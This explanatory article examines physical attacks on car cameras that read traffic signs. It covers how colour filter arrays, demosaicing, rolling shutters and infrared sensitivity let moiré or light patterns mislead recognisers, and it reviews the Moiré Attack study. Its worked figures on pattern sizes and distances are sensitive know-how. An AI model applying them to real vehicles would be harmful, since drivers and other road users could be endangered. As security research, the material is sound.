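# Physical attacks on the cameras that read traffic signs, including injection through the colour filter array

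## How does a car's camera read a road sign?

Traffic-sign recognition is software that finds road signs in camera images and identifies what each one means. It is now common in cars. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) checked the websites and manuals of the fifteen best-selling car brands in the United States and found direct evidence that at least thirteen use a windscreen camera for it. Some cars only show the result to the driver, for example as a speed-limit symbol on the display, while others can slow down or stop in response.

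The software reads the sign from an image that the camera has assembled from incomplete measurements. A colour sensor measures one colour at each pixel, and a processor estimates the other two. The camera usually records the rows of the image at slightly different moments. Its silicon sensor also responds to some light that people cannot see. These properties can put things into the image that a person looking at the same sign does not see. A physical attack on the camera exploits them from outside the car, using a pattern, a lamp or a radio signal to make the software read a false sign.

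*A Simulation Framework for Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors* (Zhang, 2024) models the process as two functions. The sensor outputs a raw, unprocessed image I with one colour value per pixel. A reconstruction function R turns I into a full-colour image, and a vision algorithm C interprets the result, so the car's answer is C(R(I)). The sign affects that answer only through I. An attacker who can change I, or find an I that R reconstructs badly, may cause a wrong answer even if C works well on ordinary images.

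### From the sign to the raw image

Kühr, Hamad and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, divide the path into four layers: the physical world, the sensor, data preparation and the application. They complain that security research has mostly looked at the street and the recognition software, and has treated the camera in between as a single box that delivers pictures. The title stands for "systematisation of knowledge", a kind of survey that sorts a research field. This one covers 77 papers, 42 on security and 35 on robustness to ordinary disturbances such as weather.

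A stop sign in daylight scatters sunlight, and the lens of a car's camera focuses a little of that light onto the image sensor, a silicon chip with millions of light-sensitive elements. On the way, the light may pass through a filter that blocks infrared. *Emergent Visual Sensors for Autonomous Vehicles* (Li, Moreau and Ibanez-Guzman, 2022) explains that engineers fit this filter because people see wavelengths of roughly 400 to 700 nanometres but silicon responds up to about 1,100, and the extra infrared light distorts the colours. Some driver-assistance cameras deliberately omit the filter because near-infrared light, which lies just beyond the red end of human vision, helps them at night. In these cameras, invisible light adds to the pixel values much as visible light does.

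Many photographic cameras also have an optical low-pass filter, a thin layer that slightly blurs the picture before the sensor samples it. The blur removes detail too fine for the pixel grid. Without the filter, fine patterns could produce moiré, which is visible bands or shapes in the picture.

The light-sensitive elements are photodiodes, which turn light into a current roughly proportional to its intensity but do not distinguish between colours. Manufacturers therefore cover the chip with a colour filter array, a mosaic of tiny filters that lets each pixel measure only one colour. The most common is the Bayer pattern, in which each two-by-two block has two green pixels, one red and one blue. Green has two because the human eye is most sensitive to it. The finished image has three colour values per pixel, so two thirds of them are estimates. An 8-megapixel sensor, the size Li and colleagues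 gave for the best automotive chips of 2022, takes 8 million measurements per frame, and the finished image holds 24 million values.

Instead of the Bayer pattern, some automotive sensors use an RCCC array (one red and three clear, unfiltered pixels in each block) or an RCCB array (one red, two clear and one blue). Engineers chose these to detect traffic lights better or to collect more light at night. In their survey, Kühr and colleagues point out that experiments with real hardware have often used smartphones or photographers' cameras. The results may not apply to cars, because an attack that depends on the exact mosaic of a phone camera may fail on an RCCB sensor or need a different design. Kühr and colleagues also found no attack or defence up to 2024 that considered the colour filter array.

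Most car cameras use CMOS sensors, the common and cheap type of image chip. These often have a rolling shutter, which exposes the image row by row, so each row records a slightly different moment. For example, if a sensor has 1,000 rows and starts each row 20 microseconds after the one above it, the bottom row starts about 20 milliseconds after the top one. This delay makes no difference for a stationary sign in steady daylight. But a lamp that switches on and off several times within those 20 milliseconds brightens some rows and leaves others dark, so the image shows stripes across the sign. A person standing beside the car sees no stripes, because human vision blends such fast flicker into a steady glow.

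One exposure is often not enough for a road scene, where a low sun and a shaded sign can share the frame. Many cameras therefore use high-dynamic-range (HDR) imaging. *Lights, Camera, Attack* (Domeke, Kühr and colleagues, 2026) describes the sequential version, in which the camera takes several exposures of different lengths and merges them. The short exposures keep detail in bright areas, and the long ones keep detail in dark areas. Merging assumes that the light stays about the same between exposures. Other sensors avoid this assumption by collecting the different brightness ranges at the same time, for instance with several light-sensitive elements in each pixel.

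In a small test in the 2024 survey, Kühr and colleagues pointed a test camera at a real stop sign ten metres away and shone a laser into the lens. Without HDR, the object detector missed the sign. With HDR and the laser both on, it found the sign with a score of 0.99 out of 1, nearly the same as with no laser, though it also mistook a building for a train, which it didn't do with the laser off. The test used one scene and one hobbyist camera module, so it is weak evidence of how often HDR would help, but it shows that a camera setting can determine whether the same software recognises the same sign. The benefit also has limits. Domeke and colleagues used pulsed light to break the steady-light assumption and got dark or washed-out frames from several cameras.

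Finally, the chip sends the raw image to a processor. In Zhang's model, each row travels as one packet of data, and radio-frequency interference can corrupt packets in transit, so an attacker can target the image without using light.

### Filling in the missing colours

The image signal processor is the hardware or software that turns a raw image into a finished colour image. *Task-Aware Image Signal Processor for Advanced Visual Perception* (2025) lists its usual steps in rough order. The processor subtracts the signal that the sensor gives in total darkness, corrects for uneven response, then replaces dead pixels with values from their neighbours. Next, it demosaics the image, estimating the two missing colour values at each pixel from neighbouring pixels. White balance then scales the three colours so that a grey surface looks grey under both yellow street lamps and a blue sky, and colour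 correction converts the camera's own colours into standard ones.

To illustrate demosaicing, the block below gives made-up pixel values, on a scale from 0 to 255, from a Bayer image of the right-hand edge of a stop sign. The two left columns lie on the red paint, and the right column lies on dark foliage behind the sign.

| | Column 1 (sign) | Column 2 (sign) | Column 3 (foliage) |
|---|---|---|---|
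| Row 1 | red 200 | green 30 | red 40 |
| Row 2 | green 30 | blue 25 | green 60 |
| Row 3 | red 196 | green 32 | red 44 |

The pixel in the middle has a blue filter, so the sensor records no red value there. The simplest method averages the four red neighbours at the corners: (200 + 40 + 196 + 44) / 4 = 120. The paint at that point would have given about 198. The missing green value is (30 + 30 + 60 + 32) / 4 = 38, close to the true value. The finished pixel is a dull brown, a colour that neither the sign nor the foliage has.

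Averaging the four red neighbours works in the middle of the sign, where they would all be about 200, but it causes errors at edges and in fine detail. Better algorithms first estimate the edge's direction and then average along it, which in this block means using only the left column to get (200 + 196) / 2 = 198. But they estimate the direction from the same sparse samples, and a fine regular pattern can cause them to pick the wrong one. Manufacturers also use different and often secret methods, so two cameras can produce different pictures from identical raw data.

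Later steps can make a false detail worse. Automatic white balance estimates the colour of the light from the image, so a large patch of false colour could in principle shift the colours elsewhere in the frame. Sharpening, which *FreqAdapt* (2026) places near the end of the chain, amplifies fine detail to offset softness from the lens and demosaicing, and it amplifies real and false detail alike. Finally, the processor reduces each colour to 8 bits, or 256 levels, and often compresses the picture.

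Engineers developed these steps to make pictures for people. Those who build for machines have begun to skip some of them, and *FreqAdapt* is about detecting objects in raw data. A Tesla network for stationary objects switched from 8-bit processed images to "10-bit photon count streams", according to release notes reprinted in Tesla Oracle's *FSD Beta 10.9 brings improvements and paves way for further enhancements*. Skipping steps avoids the faults they would have added, but the filter array and the rolling shutter still affect the data because they act before any processor receives it.

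### From the picture to a sign the car acts on

To recognise a sign, the software has to find it in the picture and decide which sign it is. An older design, described in *DARTS* (2018), does these separately. The software first smooths the frame, extracts the edges and searches them for circles. It then cuts out each circle, resizes it to a standard size and passes it to a neural network, which gives a confidence score to every type of sign it was trained to recognise. The software chooses the label with the highest score, but if that score is below a threshold, it discards the circle as a false alarm.

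Newer systems use neural networks both to find signs and to label them. One-stage detectors such as YOLO find and label objects in a single pass and are fast. Two-stage detectors such as Faster R-CNN first propose regions and then label them, which is slower but tends to be more accurate. An attack can therefore succeed either by keeping the software from finding the sign or by making it label the sign as another type.

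How much a false colour matters depends on the recogniser. *bAdvertisement* (2022) projected road signs in correct and incorrect colours onto a screen in front of a Mobileye 630 PRO, a commercial driver-assistance camera. The camera accepted all of them as real signs, and the paper concluded that it goes by shape and ignores colour. An attack that only tints a sign would probably not work against such a device, but stripes or false edges might, because they change the shapes.

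A car films a sign over many frames as it passes, so a single wrong frame seldom determines how the car responds. Over those frames, the sign grows in the picture and moves towards its edge. *Invisible Optical Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign against Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), on a rolling-shutter attack, states that the recogniser must give the same wrong answer over enough consecutive frames to mislead the car. Stripes that drift across the sign, or change as it grows, will tend to produce a different answer each time.

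Ordinary object tracking carries a detection forward from frame to frame for a short time, typically under three seconds. In cars on sale, Wang and colleagues observed that once the system had detected a sign, it kept the sign's type and position in memory until the car had passed the spot, however long that took. An attack on such a system can plant a false sign by working just once, but to hide a real sign it has to work at every moment when the car could otherwise detect it.

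Suppose there are ten such moments and that they are independent, which is not quite true because neighbouring frames look alike. An attack with a 90% chance of working at each moment has a probability of 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, of hiding the sign from the car. An attack with only a 10% chance at each moment still has a probability of 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, of planting a false sign. A success rate counted in frames can therefore badly overstate the danger of hiding a sign and understate the danger of planting a false one.

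### What attackers want, know and touch

Researchers sort attacks on traffic-sign recognition into three types by goal. An appearing attack makes the recogniser detect a sign that isn't there, a hiding attack makes it miss a real sign, and an altering attack makes it mistake one sign for another, such as a stop sign for a speed limit sign. Blinding a camera with a strong light usually hides any sign in view, but it also disturbs the rest of the picture.

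People can see some of these attacks. In the classic method, the attacker puts a printed sticker on the sign. People notice the sticker and still read the sign correctly, but the software misreads it. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, took this further with patterns that look to people like advertising logos or graffiti but that the software recognises as a road sign. In such attacks, the camera captures much the same image as the driver sees, but the software interprets it differently.

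Attacks that exploit how the camera works make it record something the driver does not see. Flickering or infrared light, for example, adds stripes or patches to the image that mislead the recogniser. Better training may teach a recogniser to ignore stickers, but if the camera has recorded a different sign from the one on the post, the image may no longer contain the information needed for the right answer. Some attacks are partly visible to people. Anyone who walks up to a fine printed pattern can see it, but not the shape it produces in the camera image.

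Researchers also grade attacks by what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the full design of the recogniser and can calculate which changes will mislead it most. In a black-box attack, the attacker has no access to the recogniser's internals, and in a grey-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge. Researchers don't always apply these terms the same way. A common method is to design the attack on a public model and then try it on an unknown one. Wang and colleagues call this black-box, while *The Outline of Deception* (2025) reports that it commonly counts as grey-box. Because the same term can cover different attacks, it helps to check what the attacker in each paper had.

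For attacks on the camera, knowing the hardware often matters more than knowing the recogniser. In *The Spectrum Strikes Back*, Kühr, Yildirim and colleagues (2026) altered signs with an infrared display. They assumed an attacker who knows nothing about the inside of the recogniser but knows whether the target car's camera lacks an infrared filter. That attacker must reach the sign once to mount the display and never touches the car. Rolling-shutter attacks generally require measurements of the particular camera model, because the stripes they produce depend on its row timing. The pulsed-light attack of Domeke and colleagues requires only a clear line to the camera and the knowledge that it merges successive exposures. They aim only to spoil the picture, not to choose which sign the car reads.

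In the 2024 survey, Kühr and colleagues tried to put such differences on one scale. They used ISO 21434, the car industry's cybersecurity standard, to rate each attack from one to four for impact and again for feasibility, then combined the two ratings into a risk level from one to five. Feasibility covers the knowledge, skill and equipment (from standard to purpose-built) an attack requires, and the distance between the attacker's equipment and the target. Of the fifteen attacks they placed at the sensor layer, they rated six as high risk.

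Those ratings are the survey's own judgements. Five of the six high-risk attacks fall in the class "under ten metres" and the sixth in "under half a metre". A car at 50 kilometres an hour covers ten metres in about 0.7 seconds. By then a driver or an automated system approaching a stop sign should already be braking, so an attack that works only at that range comes too late for many purposes, unless the car is moving slowly or standing still.

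How much harm a false reading can do depends on how the car uses it and whether a driver can correct it. If the car only displays the speed limit, a driver who sees the real sign can ignore the display. If the car brakes or accelerates by itself, the driver has to notice the error and react, and an attack that leaves no visible trace on the sign gives no warning. Ma and colleagues give the example of a false limit of 5 kilometres an hour on a motorway, which makes the car slow abruptly. Drivers behind can't see any reason for it, and the next car may run into it. If an attack hides a stop sign from the camera, the car drives into a junction where other drivers expect it to stop. In a driverless car, nobody on board is checking the camera's reading against the sign.

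## How can a camera record shapes that a person does not see in a pattern?

A digital camera measures light only at the points of its pixel grid. If a pattern changes too quickly from one pixel to the next, the camera's measurements can match those of a coarser pattern that isn't there. Engineers call this error aliasing. As a pattern gets finer, aliasing on a colour sensor affects red and blue before green, and it can turn plain grey stripes into wide coloured bands.

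### When the samples are too sparse

The spatial frequency of a striped pattern is the number of light-dark cycles per pixel of the image. Stripes that repeat every ten pixels have a frequency of 0.1 cycles per pixel, and ten samples per cycle describe them well. A sensor needs more than two samples per cycle to record each rise and fall in brightness. A sensor that takes s samples per pixel width can therefore correctly record frequencies below s/2, which is called the Nyquist limit. A monochrome sensor takes one sample per pixel, so its limit is 0.5 cycles per pixel, or stripes that repeat every two pixels.

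Above the limit, the samples fit a lower frequency just as well as the true one, and the picture shows the lower one:

false frequency = |f − N × s|

Here f is the true frequency and N is the whole number nearest to f/s. For example, stripes with 0.9 cycles per pixel on a monochrome sensor have a false frequency of |0.9 − 1| = 0.1. Each sample lands nine tenths of a cycle after the last one, which gives the same value as landing one tenth of a cycle before it. The picture shows stripes repeating every ten pixels, nine times as wide as the real ones.

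The visible result is moiré, which *Moiré Video Authentication* (2026) defines as the large-scale pattern that emerges when two fine repeating structures overlap and their spatial frequencies differ slightly. In a photograph, one structure is in the scene and the other is the sensor's grid. *mQRCode* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2019) explains the effect as multiplication. At each point, the light that passes through a mosaic of filters is the scene's brightness times the filter's transparency. Multiplying two waves with frequencies f₁ and f₂ creates waves at f₁ + f₂ and f₁ − f₂. If f₁ and f₂ are nearly equal, the wave at f₁ − f₂ has a very low frequency and appears as broad bands. The aliasing formula gives the same difference, with N × s in place of f₂.

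This can happen without an attacker. *NTIRE 2020 Challenge on Image Demoireing* (2020), a competition to remove moiré from photographs, gives clothing and the tiles of distant buildings as typical causes.

### Why red and blue go wrong first

In the Bayer pattern, red pixels occupy every second column and blue pixels the columns in between. Each of these colours is therefore sampled only once every two pixels across a row, so its Nyquist limit is 0.25 cycles per pixel, half that of a monochrome sensor. Red and blue pixels record stripes correctly only if the stripes repeat at intervals of more than four pixels. Green pixels can record finer stripes, because any two neighbouring rows together have a green pixel in every column.

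Suppose a surface has vertical grey stripes that repeat every 2.1 pixels in the image. Their frequency is 1/2.1, or about 0.476 cycles per pixel, so a monochrome sensor could just record them. For red, the formula gives |1/2.1 − 1/2| = 1/42. The red values therefore rise and fall once every 42 pixels, in bands 20 times as wide as the stripes. Blue pixels have the same spacing as red ones, so the blue bands are equally wide.

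The red and blue bands are in opposite phase, meaning that red is brightest where blue is darkest. To see why, number the columns from 0, with red in the even columns and blue in the odd ones, and let the brightness at column x be 100 + 100 cos(2πx/2.1). Since 1/2.1 equals 1/2 − 1/42, the cosine is the same as cos(πx − 2πx/42). In even columns, πx is a whole number of turns and drops out, which leaves cos(2πx/42). In odd columns, half a turn is left over and reverses the sign, which gives −cos(2πx/42). Some values from this calculation are:

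| Red column | Red value | Nearby blue column | Blue value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 107 | 11 | 107 |
| 20 | 1 | 21 | 200 |
| 32 | 107 | 31 | 107 |
| 42 | 200 | 43 | 1 |

Real pixels collect light across their width, which would reduce these swings by about a third but leave the bands where they are.

Demosaicing then turns the red and blue values into visible colour. If it simply averages neighbouring pixels, the red pixel at column 0 keeps its red value of 200 and gets a blue value of 1. Its green value is about 100, because two of its four green neighbours lie on a light stripe and two on a dark one, so the pixel appears orange. At column 20 the values are red 1, green 100 and blue 198, a strong blue. Around columns 10 and 31 the three values are close together and the picture is nearly grey. The finished image therefore has alternating orange and blue bands, although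 the surface has only greys.

These bands differ much more in colour than in brightness, because the rise in red offsets the fall in blue. A common formula for converting colour to greyscale weights red by 0.299, green by 0.587 and blue by 0.114. It gives the orange bands a brightness of about 119 and the blue ones about 82, a difference of 37, while the red values differ by 199. The bands would therefore probably affect a recogniser that ignores colour, such as the driver-assistance camera in *bAdvertisement*, less than one that relies on it.

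The filter arrays made for cars should behave somewhat differently from a Bayer array. An RCCB sensor has red and blue pixels at the same spacing as a Bayer sensor, so the same stripes should produce red and blue bands of the same width, though the clear pixels would alter the final colours. An RCCC sensor has no blue pixels, so it produces no blue bands.

### The choice of demosaicing algorithm

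A better algorithm than simple averaging could recover the grey stripes in this example. The red pixel in column 0 and the green pixels above and below it all have the value 200, which suggests that the surface is grey there and that the variation runs from left to right. An algorithm that estimates green along the stripes and assumes that colour differences change slowly would give nearly correct values for all three colours.

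In *Frequency-Domain Methods for Demosaicking of Bayer-Sampled Color Images*, Dubois explains this by treating a Bayer image as a brightness signal plus colour signals carried by rapid alternations between pixels. One colour signal is the difference between red and blue, which Singh and Singh (2023) write as R − B in *Double Binnable RGB, RGBW and LMS Color Filter Arrays*. The image contains two copies of this signal, one alternating horizontally and the other vertically, both at 0.5 cycles per pixel. The stripes, at 0.476 cycles per pixel, are so close in frequency to the horizontal copy that an algorithm relying on that copy treats grey detail as colour. The difference between the two frequencies is 1/42 cycles per pixel, which is the frequency of the bands. Because the signal is red minus blue, the error raises one of these colours where it lowers the other.

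Dubois uses whichever copy is cleaner to estimate the colour. Fine horizontal variation in brightness overlaps mainly with the horizontal copy, so the vertical copy still gives a good estimate. *Frequency Domain Analysis and Associated Demosaicking Algorithms for the Bayer Structure* shows that the reverse can also happen, with fine colour detail creating false brightness patterns that look like a zip. These patterns could matter more to a recogniser that relies on shape.

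Liu, Yang and Chen (2025) show how much the demosaicking algorithm matters in *Frequency Enhancement for Image Demosaicking*. They drew 37 small images of fine coloured lines, including contour lines and nested polygons, sampled them through a simulated Bayer pattern and reconstructed them with eleven methods. They scored the results in decibels, where ten more decibels mean a tenth of the mean squared error. Without added noise, the scores ran from 18.9 for the worst method to 32.5 for their own neural network, so the worst had about 23 times the mean squared error of the best. Their network scored much higher, 43.4 decibels, on a standard set of ordinary photographs. Many of the lines in the drawn images were only one pixel wide, and some of their colour was permanently lost.

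Liu and colleagues chose these images because they are hard, and they did not test a car's image signal processor. But they found that in most cases the false low frequencies are absent from the raw image as a whole and arise when demosaicing fails to separate the three colours.

The shapes a camera records also depend on its filter array. Singh and Singh studied Quad Bayer, a mosaic common in phones, in which each colour covers a block of two by two pixels. Its colour signals alternate at only 0.25 cycles per pixel, in the middle of the range of ordinary detail. In their simulations it scored 38.4 decibels on a set of photographs, close to the 38.9 of a rival mosaic with added clear pixels. On newsprint, which is full of fine irregular detail, it scored 37.5 and the rival 45.2. Moiré photographed with such a phone is therefore poor evidence of what a car's camera would record.

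### One metre changes the picture

So far the stripes have had a fixed size in the image, but they grow as a car approaches the surface. The stripe period in the image, in pixels, is the focal length in pixels times the real period, divided by the distance. For a focal length of 2,000 pixels and stripes that repeat every 21 millimetres, the period at d metres is 2,000 × 0.021/d, or 42/d pixels. Putting this into the aliasing formula gives a band period of 42/|d − 21| pixels, which holds for distances between about 10.5 and 31.5 metres. The last column below shows how many bands fit across a surface 75 centimetres wide.

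| Distance | Stripe period in the image | Band period | Bands across the surface |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 m | 1.91 pixels | 42 pixels | 1.6 |
| 21 m | 2.00 pixels | infinite | none |
| 20 m | 2.10 pixels | 42 pixels | 1.8 |
| 19 m | 2.21 pixels | 21 pixels | 3.8 |
| 18 m | 2.33 pixels | 14 pixels | 6.0 |

At 21 metres, every red pixel falls on the same part of a stripe and every blue pixel on the opposite part. The surface then has a uniform tint in the image, and the colour depends on how the stripes line up with the pixels. Closer than 10.5 metres, the stripes repeat at intervals of more than four pixels, and the false bands disappear.

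A car at 50 kilometres an hour covers 13.9 metres a second, or about half a metre per frame at 30 frames a second. The recorded pattern therefore changes from the uniform tint at 21 metres to nearly four bands at 19 metres in about four frames. The band period stays between 30 and 60 pixels for only 0.7 metres, or one and a half frames. That is far too brief to hide a real sign, though it might be enough to make the camera detect a false one. At 5 kilometres an hour, the car would take about 15 frames to cover the same 0.7 metres.

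In *Stitched Panoramas from Toy Airborne Video Cameras*, Goudeseune (2013) used a toy helicopter to film three farm roofs with identical corrugations. Each roof appeared with a different pattern of magenta and cyan bands, although the roofs differed only in their distance from the camera. The bands also shifted from frame to frame as the helicopter moved. Goudeseune notes that better cameras suppress such patterns with a filter, so his eight-gram camera probably showed them unusually clearly.

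The angle of view also changes the bands. If the surface in the example turns away from the camera at 20 metres, its stripes look narrower. At about 18 degrees, their period shrinks from 2.1 to 2.0 pixels and the bands vanish. Turning also puts one side of the surface further away than the other, so the bands differ in width across it. Camera roll has an even stronger effect, as one degree of roll relative to the stripes tilts the bands by about 19 degrees. *Towards Efficient and Scale-Robust Ultra-High-Definition Image Demoireing* (2022), on photographs of screens, likewise attributes the varied shapes and scales of moiré to the angle and distance between screen and sensor.

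A different camera shifts all these distances. *UniDemoiré* (2025) lists the pixel density of the sensor and the focal length of the lens among the things that determine moiré. In the example, a camera with a 5% longer focal length (2,100 pixels instead of 2,000) would record the 42-pixel bands at 21 metres, where the first camera records a uniform tint.

### What a person sees

At 20 metres, stripes that repeat every 21 millimetres have a frequency of about 17 cycles per degree of the visual field. Normal "20/20" eyesight can resolve 30 cycles per degree. Ashraf, Chapiro and Mantiuk (2025), in *Resolution limit of the eye*, found that many people do better. They moved a screen towards and away from 18 observers and measured the finest high-contrast pattern that each could detect. For black and white, the average was 94 pixels per degree, or 47 cycles per degree. The average was nearly as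 high for red and green, at 89 pixels per degree, but only 53 for yellow and violet.

A person with 20/20 vision could therefore make out the stripes from about 36 metres, and the average observer in that experiment from about 57. A driver would probably see less through a windscreen while moving, and less again when looking elsewhere. At 20 degrees from the centre of gaze, the typical observer's limit fell to 22 pixels per degree, or 11 cycles per degree, which is too coarse for these stripes. Someone who looks straight at the surface from 20 metres sees the stripes but not the orange and blue bands, which exist only in the camera's image. A figure made of such bands is "hidden" in the sense that people don't see the figure, even if they can see that the surface is striped.

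A camera can record shapes that a person does not see because it samples the scene more coarsely than the eye does. With a focal length of 2,000 pixels, it has about 35 pixels per degree near the centre of the picture. The finest stripes it can record correctly, its Nyquist limit, are therefore about 17 cycles per degree for a monochrome sensor and about 9 for red and blue. Niu, Guo and Wang (2021) explain in *Moiré Attack (MA)* that the eye's optics blur tiny coloured dots and its nerve cells pool them into one colour, while a camera samples colour at regular, separate points. A sharper camera would narrow the gap between what it records and what a person sees, because it would record the stripes correctly from further away.

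If a pattern were fine enough to look plain to a person, any false bands in the camera's image would be faint. To exceed the average limit of human vision, 47 cycles per degree, at 20 metres, the stripes would have to repeat every 7.4 millimetres or less, which is about three quarters of a pixel in the image. Each pixel would then average over more than a whole cycle, leaving about a fifth of the original contrast, and lens blur would reduce it further.

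### How bands can form a figure

Evenly spaced stripes only produce more stripes, but displacing some of them can produce a recognisable shape because moiré magnifies the displacement. *Moiré Photo Restoration Using Multiresolution Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) notes that even the slightest misalignment between two fine patterns can create a large, easily visible pattern. In the example, moving the stripes sideways by one pixel moves the bands 20 pixels in the opposite direction, and moving the stripes by half their period swaps orange and blue.

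If the stripes are displaced in only one part of the surface, that part has a different colour from its surroundings in the camera's image and appears as a shape. Pan and colleagues state the general rule that, at each point, the phase of the moiré is the phase of the pattern minus the phase of the filter array. The array is fixed, so local shifts in the pattern produce the shape. A person sees stripes of the same width and average brightness inside and outside the outline. The concealment isn't perfect, because abrupt shifts left faint lines at the borders in the patterns that Pan and colleagues made.

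To protect mobile payments, they hid a QR code in a fine pattern on a phone screen so that it appeared only to a camera in a set position, such as 30 centimetres straight in front. All five cameras they tested recovered the code every time from that position, but none could from 10 centimetres too near or too far, or from 20 degrees to the side. All five could read an ordinary QR code from anywhere within three metres and from almost any angle.

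The experiment confirms that a camera can record a detailed figure that people don't see in the pattern, but the conditions were much easier than on a road. The software combined about ten frames on average to recover a code. The twenty volunteers had a box on the phone's screen to help them aim, and nine in ten had read a code within 3.4 seconds, compared with 1.8 seconds for an ordinary one. A passing car doesn't adjust its position to make a figure clearer. However, software must get nearly every block of a QR code right to read it, while traffic-sign recognition might respond to a rough shape. The tolerance for a false sign could therefore be wider than 10 centimetres or 20 degrees, but only tests with sign recognisers can show by how much.

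### Blur and movement

The bands cannot be stronger than the stripes that reach the sensor. A lens that is slightly out of focus lowers the contrast of the stripes, which makes the bands fade but does not change the bands' spacing. Pan and colleagues saw their figures fade or disappear when the camera was out of focus. An optical low-pass filter is designed to have the same effect.

Movement during the exposure has a similar effect. If the image slides sideways by 2.1 pixels while the shutter is open, every pixel collects light from one full cycle of the stripes and records an even grey. A camera with a focal length of 2,000 pixels only has to turn 0.06 degrees for this to happen. Movement up or down blurs the stripes much less because it runs along them. In bright daylight, a short exposure leaves little time for movement, so this blur is more likely at dusk.

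Movement between exposures leaves each frame sharp but moves the bands. A sideways shift of one pixel, too small to matter for an ordinary sign, moves them by half the width of a 40-pixel figure. Pan and colleagues needed 1.7 times as many frames to read the hidden codes when the phone was on a bus or in a taxi as when it was still. On a high-speed train, which rides more smoothly, movement made little difference.

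Smoothing the picture in software doesn't work as well as blur in the lens, because the false bands are already 42 pixels wide after demosaicing. A sign 75 centimetres across is only 75 pixels wide at 20 metres, so a blur strong enough to remove the bands would also remove the writing on a real sign.

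## What have attacks through the colour filter array shown?

The earliest attack built on these false patterns is the Moiré Attack, which Niu and colleagues presented in 2021 at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. In one of their scenarios, a self-driving car films one of the many screens along city streets, and the moiré in its image makes it misread the scene. They experimented mainly with computer simulations on ordinary photographs rather than road signs. A second attack, published in December 2024, targets traffic signs directly.

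### Real photographs of screens

Niu and colleagues started with a small physical test. They showed images on four displays, including an outdoor panel and a computer monitor, and photographed them from several angles with three cameras, two of them phones. They then gave the original images and the photographs to image classifiers, neural networks that assign one label to a whole picture. They showed examples of photographs that the classifiers labelled wrongly and others that they labelled correctly, but gave no overall rate. The test therefore shows that moiré from a real screen can accompany a wrong label, but not how often it does.

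Such moiré also probably wouldn't appear at road distances. The pixels of a 55-inch full-HD television are about 0.6 millimetres apart. From 20 metres, each pixel of a camera with a focal length of 2,000 pixels spans the width of about 17 screen pixels, and averaging over them leaves at most about 2% of the screen grid's contrast. For this camera, the moiré would be strong only within a metre or two of the screen. Display boards with points of light a centimetre or two apart could produce it from much further away, but Niu and colleagues did not report testing any.

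### The attack in simulation

For the main experiments, Niu and colleagues wrote a program that imitates photographing a screen. It takes an ordinary digital picture and works in six steps:

1. It resizes the picture to fit the simulated screen.
2. It replaces each pixel with a three-by-three block of red, green and blue elements, like those of an LCD screen. Each element shows only one colour, so the picture gets darker.
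3. It rotates the picture by a random angle and adds lens distortion, to imitate different camera positions.
4. It samples the result through a Bayer pattern to get a raw image. This is where the screen's grid meets the sensor's grid and moiré arises.
5. It adds a small error to each raw value. Earlier simulations had used random errors here, because real sensors are noisy. Niu and colleagues calculated the errors instead.
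6. It demosaics the raw image by simple averaging and removes noise with a standard function.

The calculated errors in step 5 turn the simulation into an attack. Niu and colleagues write the whole program as a function g, so that the final image is x\* = g(x, δ, κ), where x is the original picture, δ the set of errors and κ the other settings. The classifier assigns each possible label a probability p(x\*). To get any wrong label, the attack looks for the errors that minimise

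log p_correct(x\*)

and to get one particular wrong label, it minimises

−log p_wanted(x\*)

No error may exceed a limit ε. With ε = 4 on a scale from 0 to 255, no raw value changes by more than 1.6% of the scale. The search starts with all errors at zero and runs for a fixed number of rounds. In each round it calculates whether raising or lowering each raw value would help the attack, and moves the value a small step in that direction. This is a white-box attack because the calculation requires access to the model's internals.

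The test set was 5,000 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures of animals and everyday things. Inception-V3, the classifier under attack, had labelled all of them correctly. With ε = 4, every attacked picture got a wrong label. When the attack aimed for the label "hen", it succeeded for 97.0% of the pictures. With ε = 2, the rates were 100% for any wrong label and 87.6% for "hen". Without the attack, rotating the pictures caused wrong labels for 12.2% of them, and rotating and dimming them caused wrong labels for 16.3%.

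The attacked pictures also misled five networks that the attack had not used in its calculations, which mislabelled between 92.7% and 98.2% of them. Four standard attacks, which add calculated errors to the finished picture without simulating a screen, misled the same five networks on only 12% to 31% of the pictures.

### How much of the effect is moiré?

Every attacked picture contained both moiré and calculated errors. Niu and colleagues gave no success rate for the simulation with the errors set to zero, which would have shown how much harm the moiré does alone. In one comparison, however, they compressed attacked pictures heavily as JPEG files. This tends to remove small errors, so the results give some indication of the moiré's effect. The table gives the share of pictures that got any wrong label.

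| Attack | Before compression | After heavy compression |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in the finished picture, no simulated screen | 98.9% | 28.6% |
| Simulated screen, errors in the finished picture | 99.8% | 85.7% |
| Simulated screen, errors in the raw image (the Moiré Attack) | 100% | 93.8% |

After compression, the Moiré Attack is 65 percentage points ahead of the attack without a simulated screen. Photographing the simulated screen accounts for 57 of those points, and placing the errors in the raw image accounts for the other 8. Demosaicing probably explains those 8 points. If the program raises one red value in the raw image by 4, the averaging in demosaicing also raises the red values of the eight surrounding pixels, by 2 or 1 each. The error becomes a smooth patch of nine pixels, which is harder for compression to remove than a single odd pixel.

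The larger gain suggests that the degraded picture itself was causing errors, which would also explain why the attack worked so well on other networks. Darkness was not the main cause, since 98.7% of the pictures still got a wrong label with ε = 4 after Niu and colleagues brightened them back to their original average brightness.

Someone outside a car can use a screen or a fine pattern to cause moiré, which may be enough to prevent a sign from being read correctly. But the 97.0% success rate for a chosen label depended on setting each raw value inside the camera, which a screen in the street can't do. Niu and colleagues called the sensor noise "uncontrollable in a sense" and wrote that the version aimed at a chosen label may be difficult to carry out in practice.

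The experiments also differ from traffic-sign recognition. Inception-V3 labels single pictures in which the object usually fills much of the image, not small signs filmed over many frames. ImageNet has 1,000 labels, including more than a hundred dog breeds, so slight distortion can easily change the label from one breed to another. Road signs are designed to look different from one another, so moiré might make a classifier mistake one for another less often.

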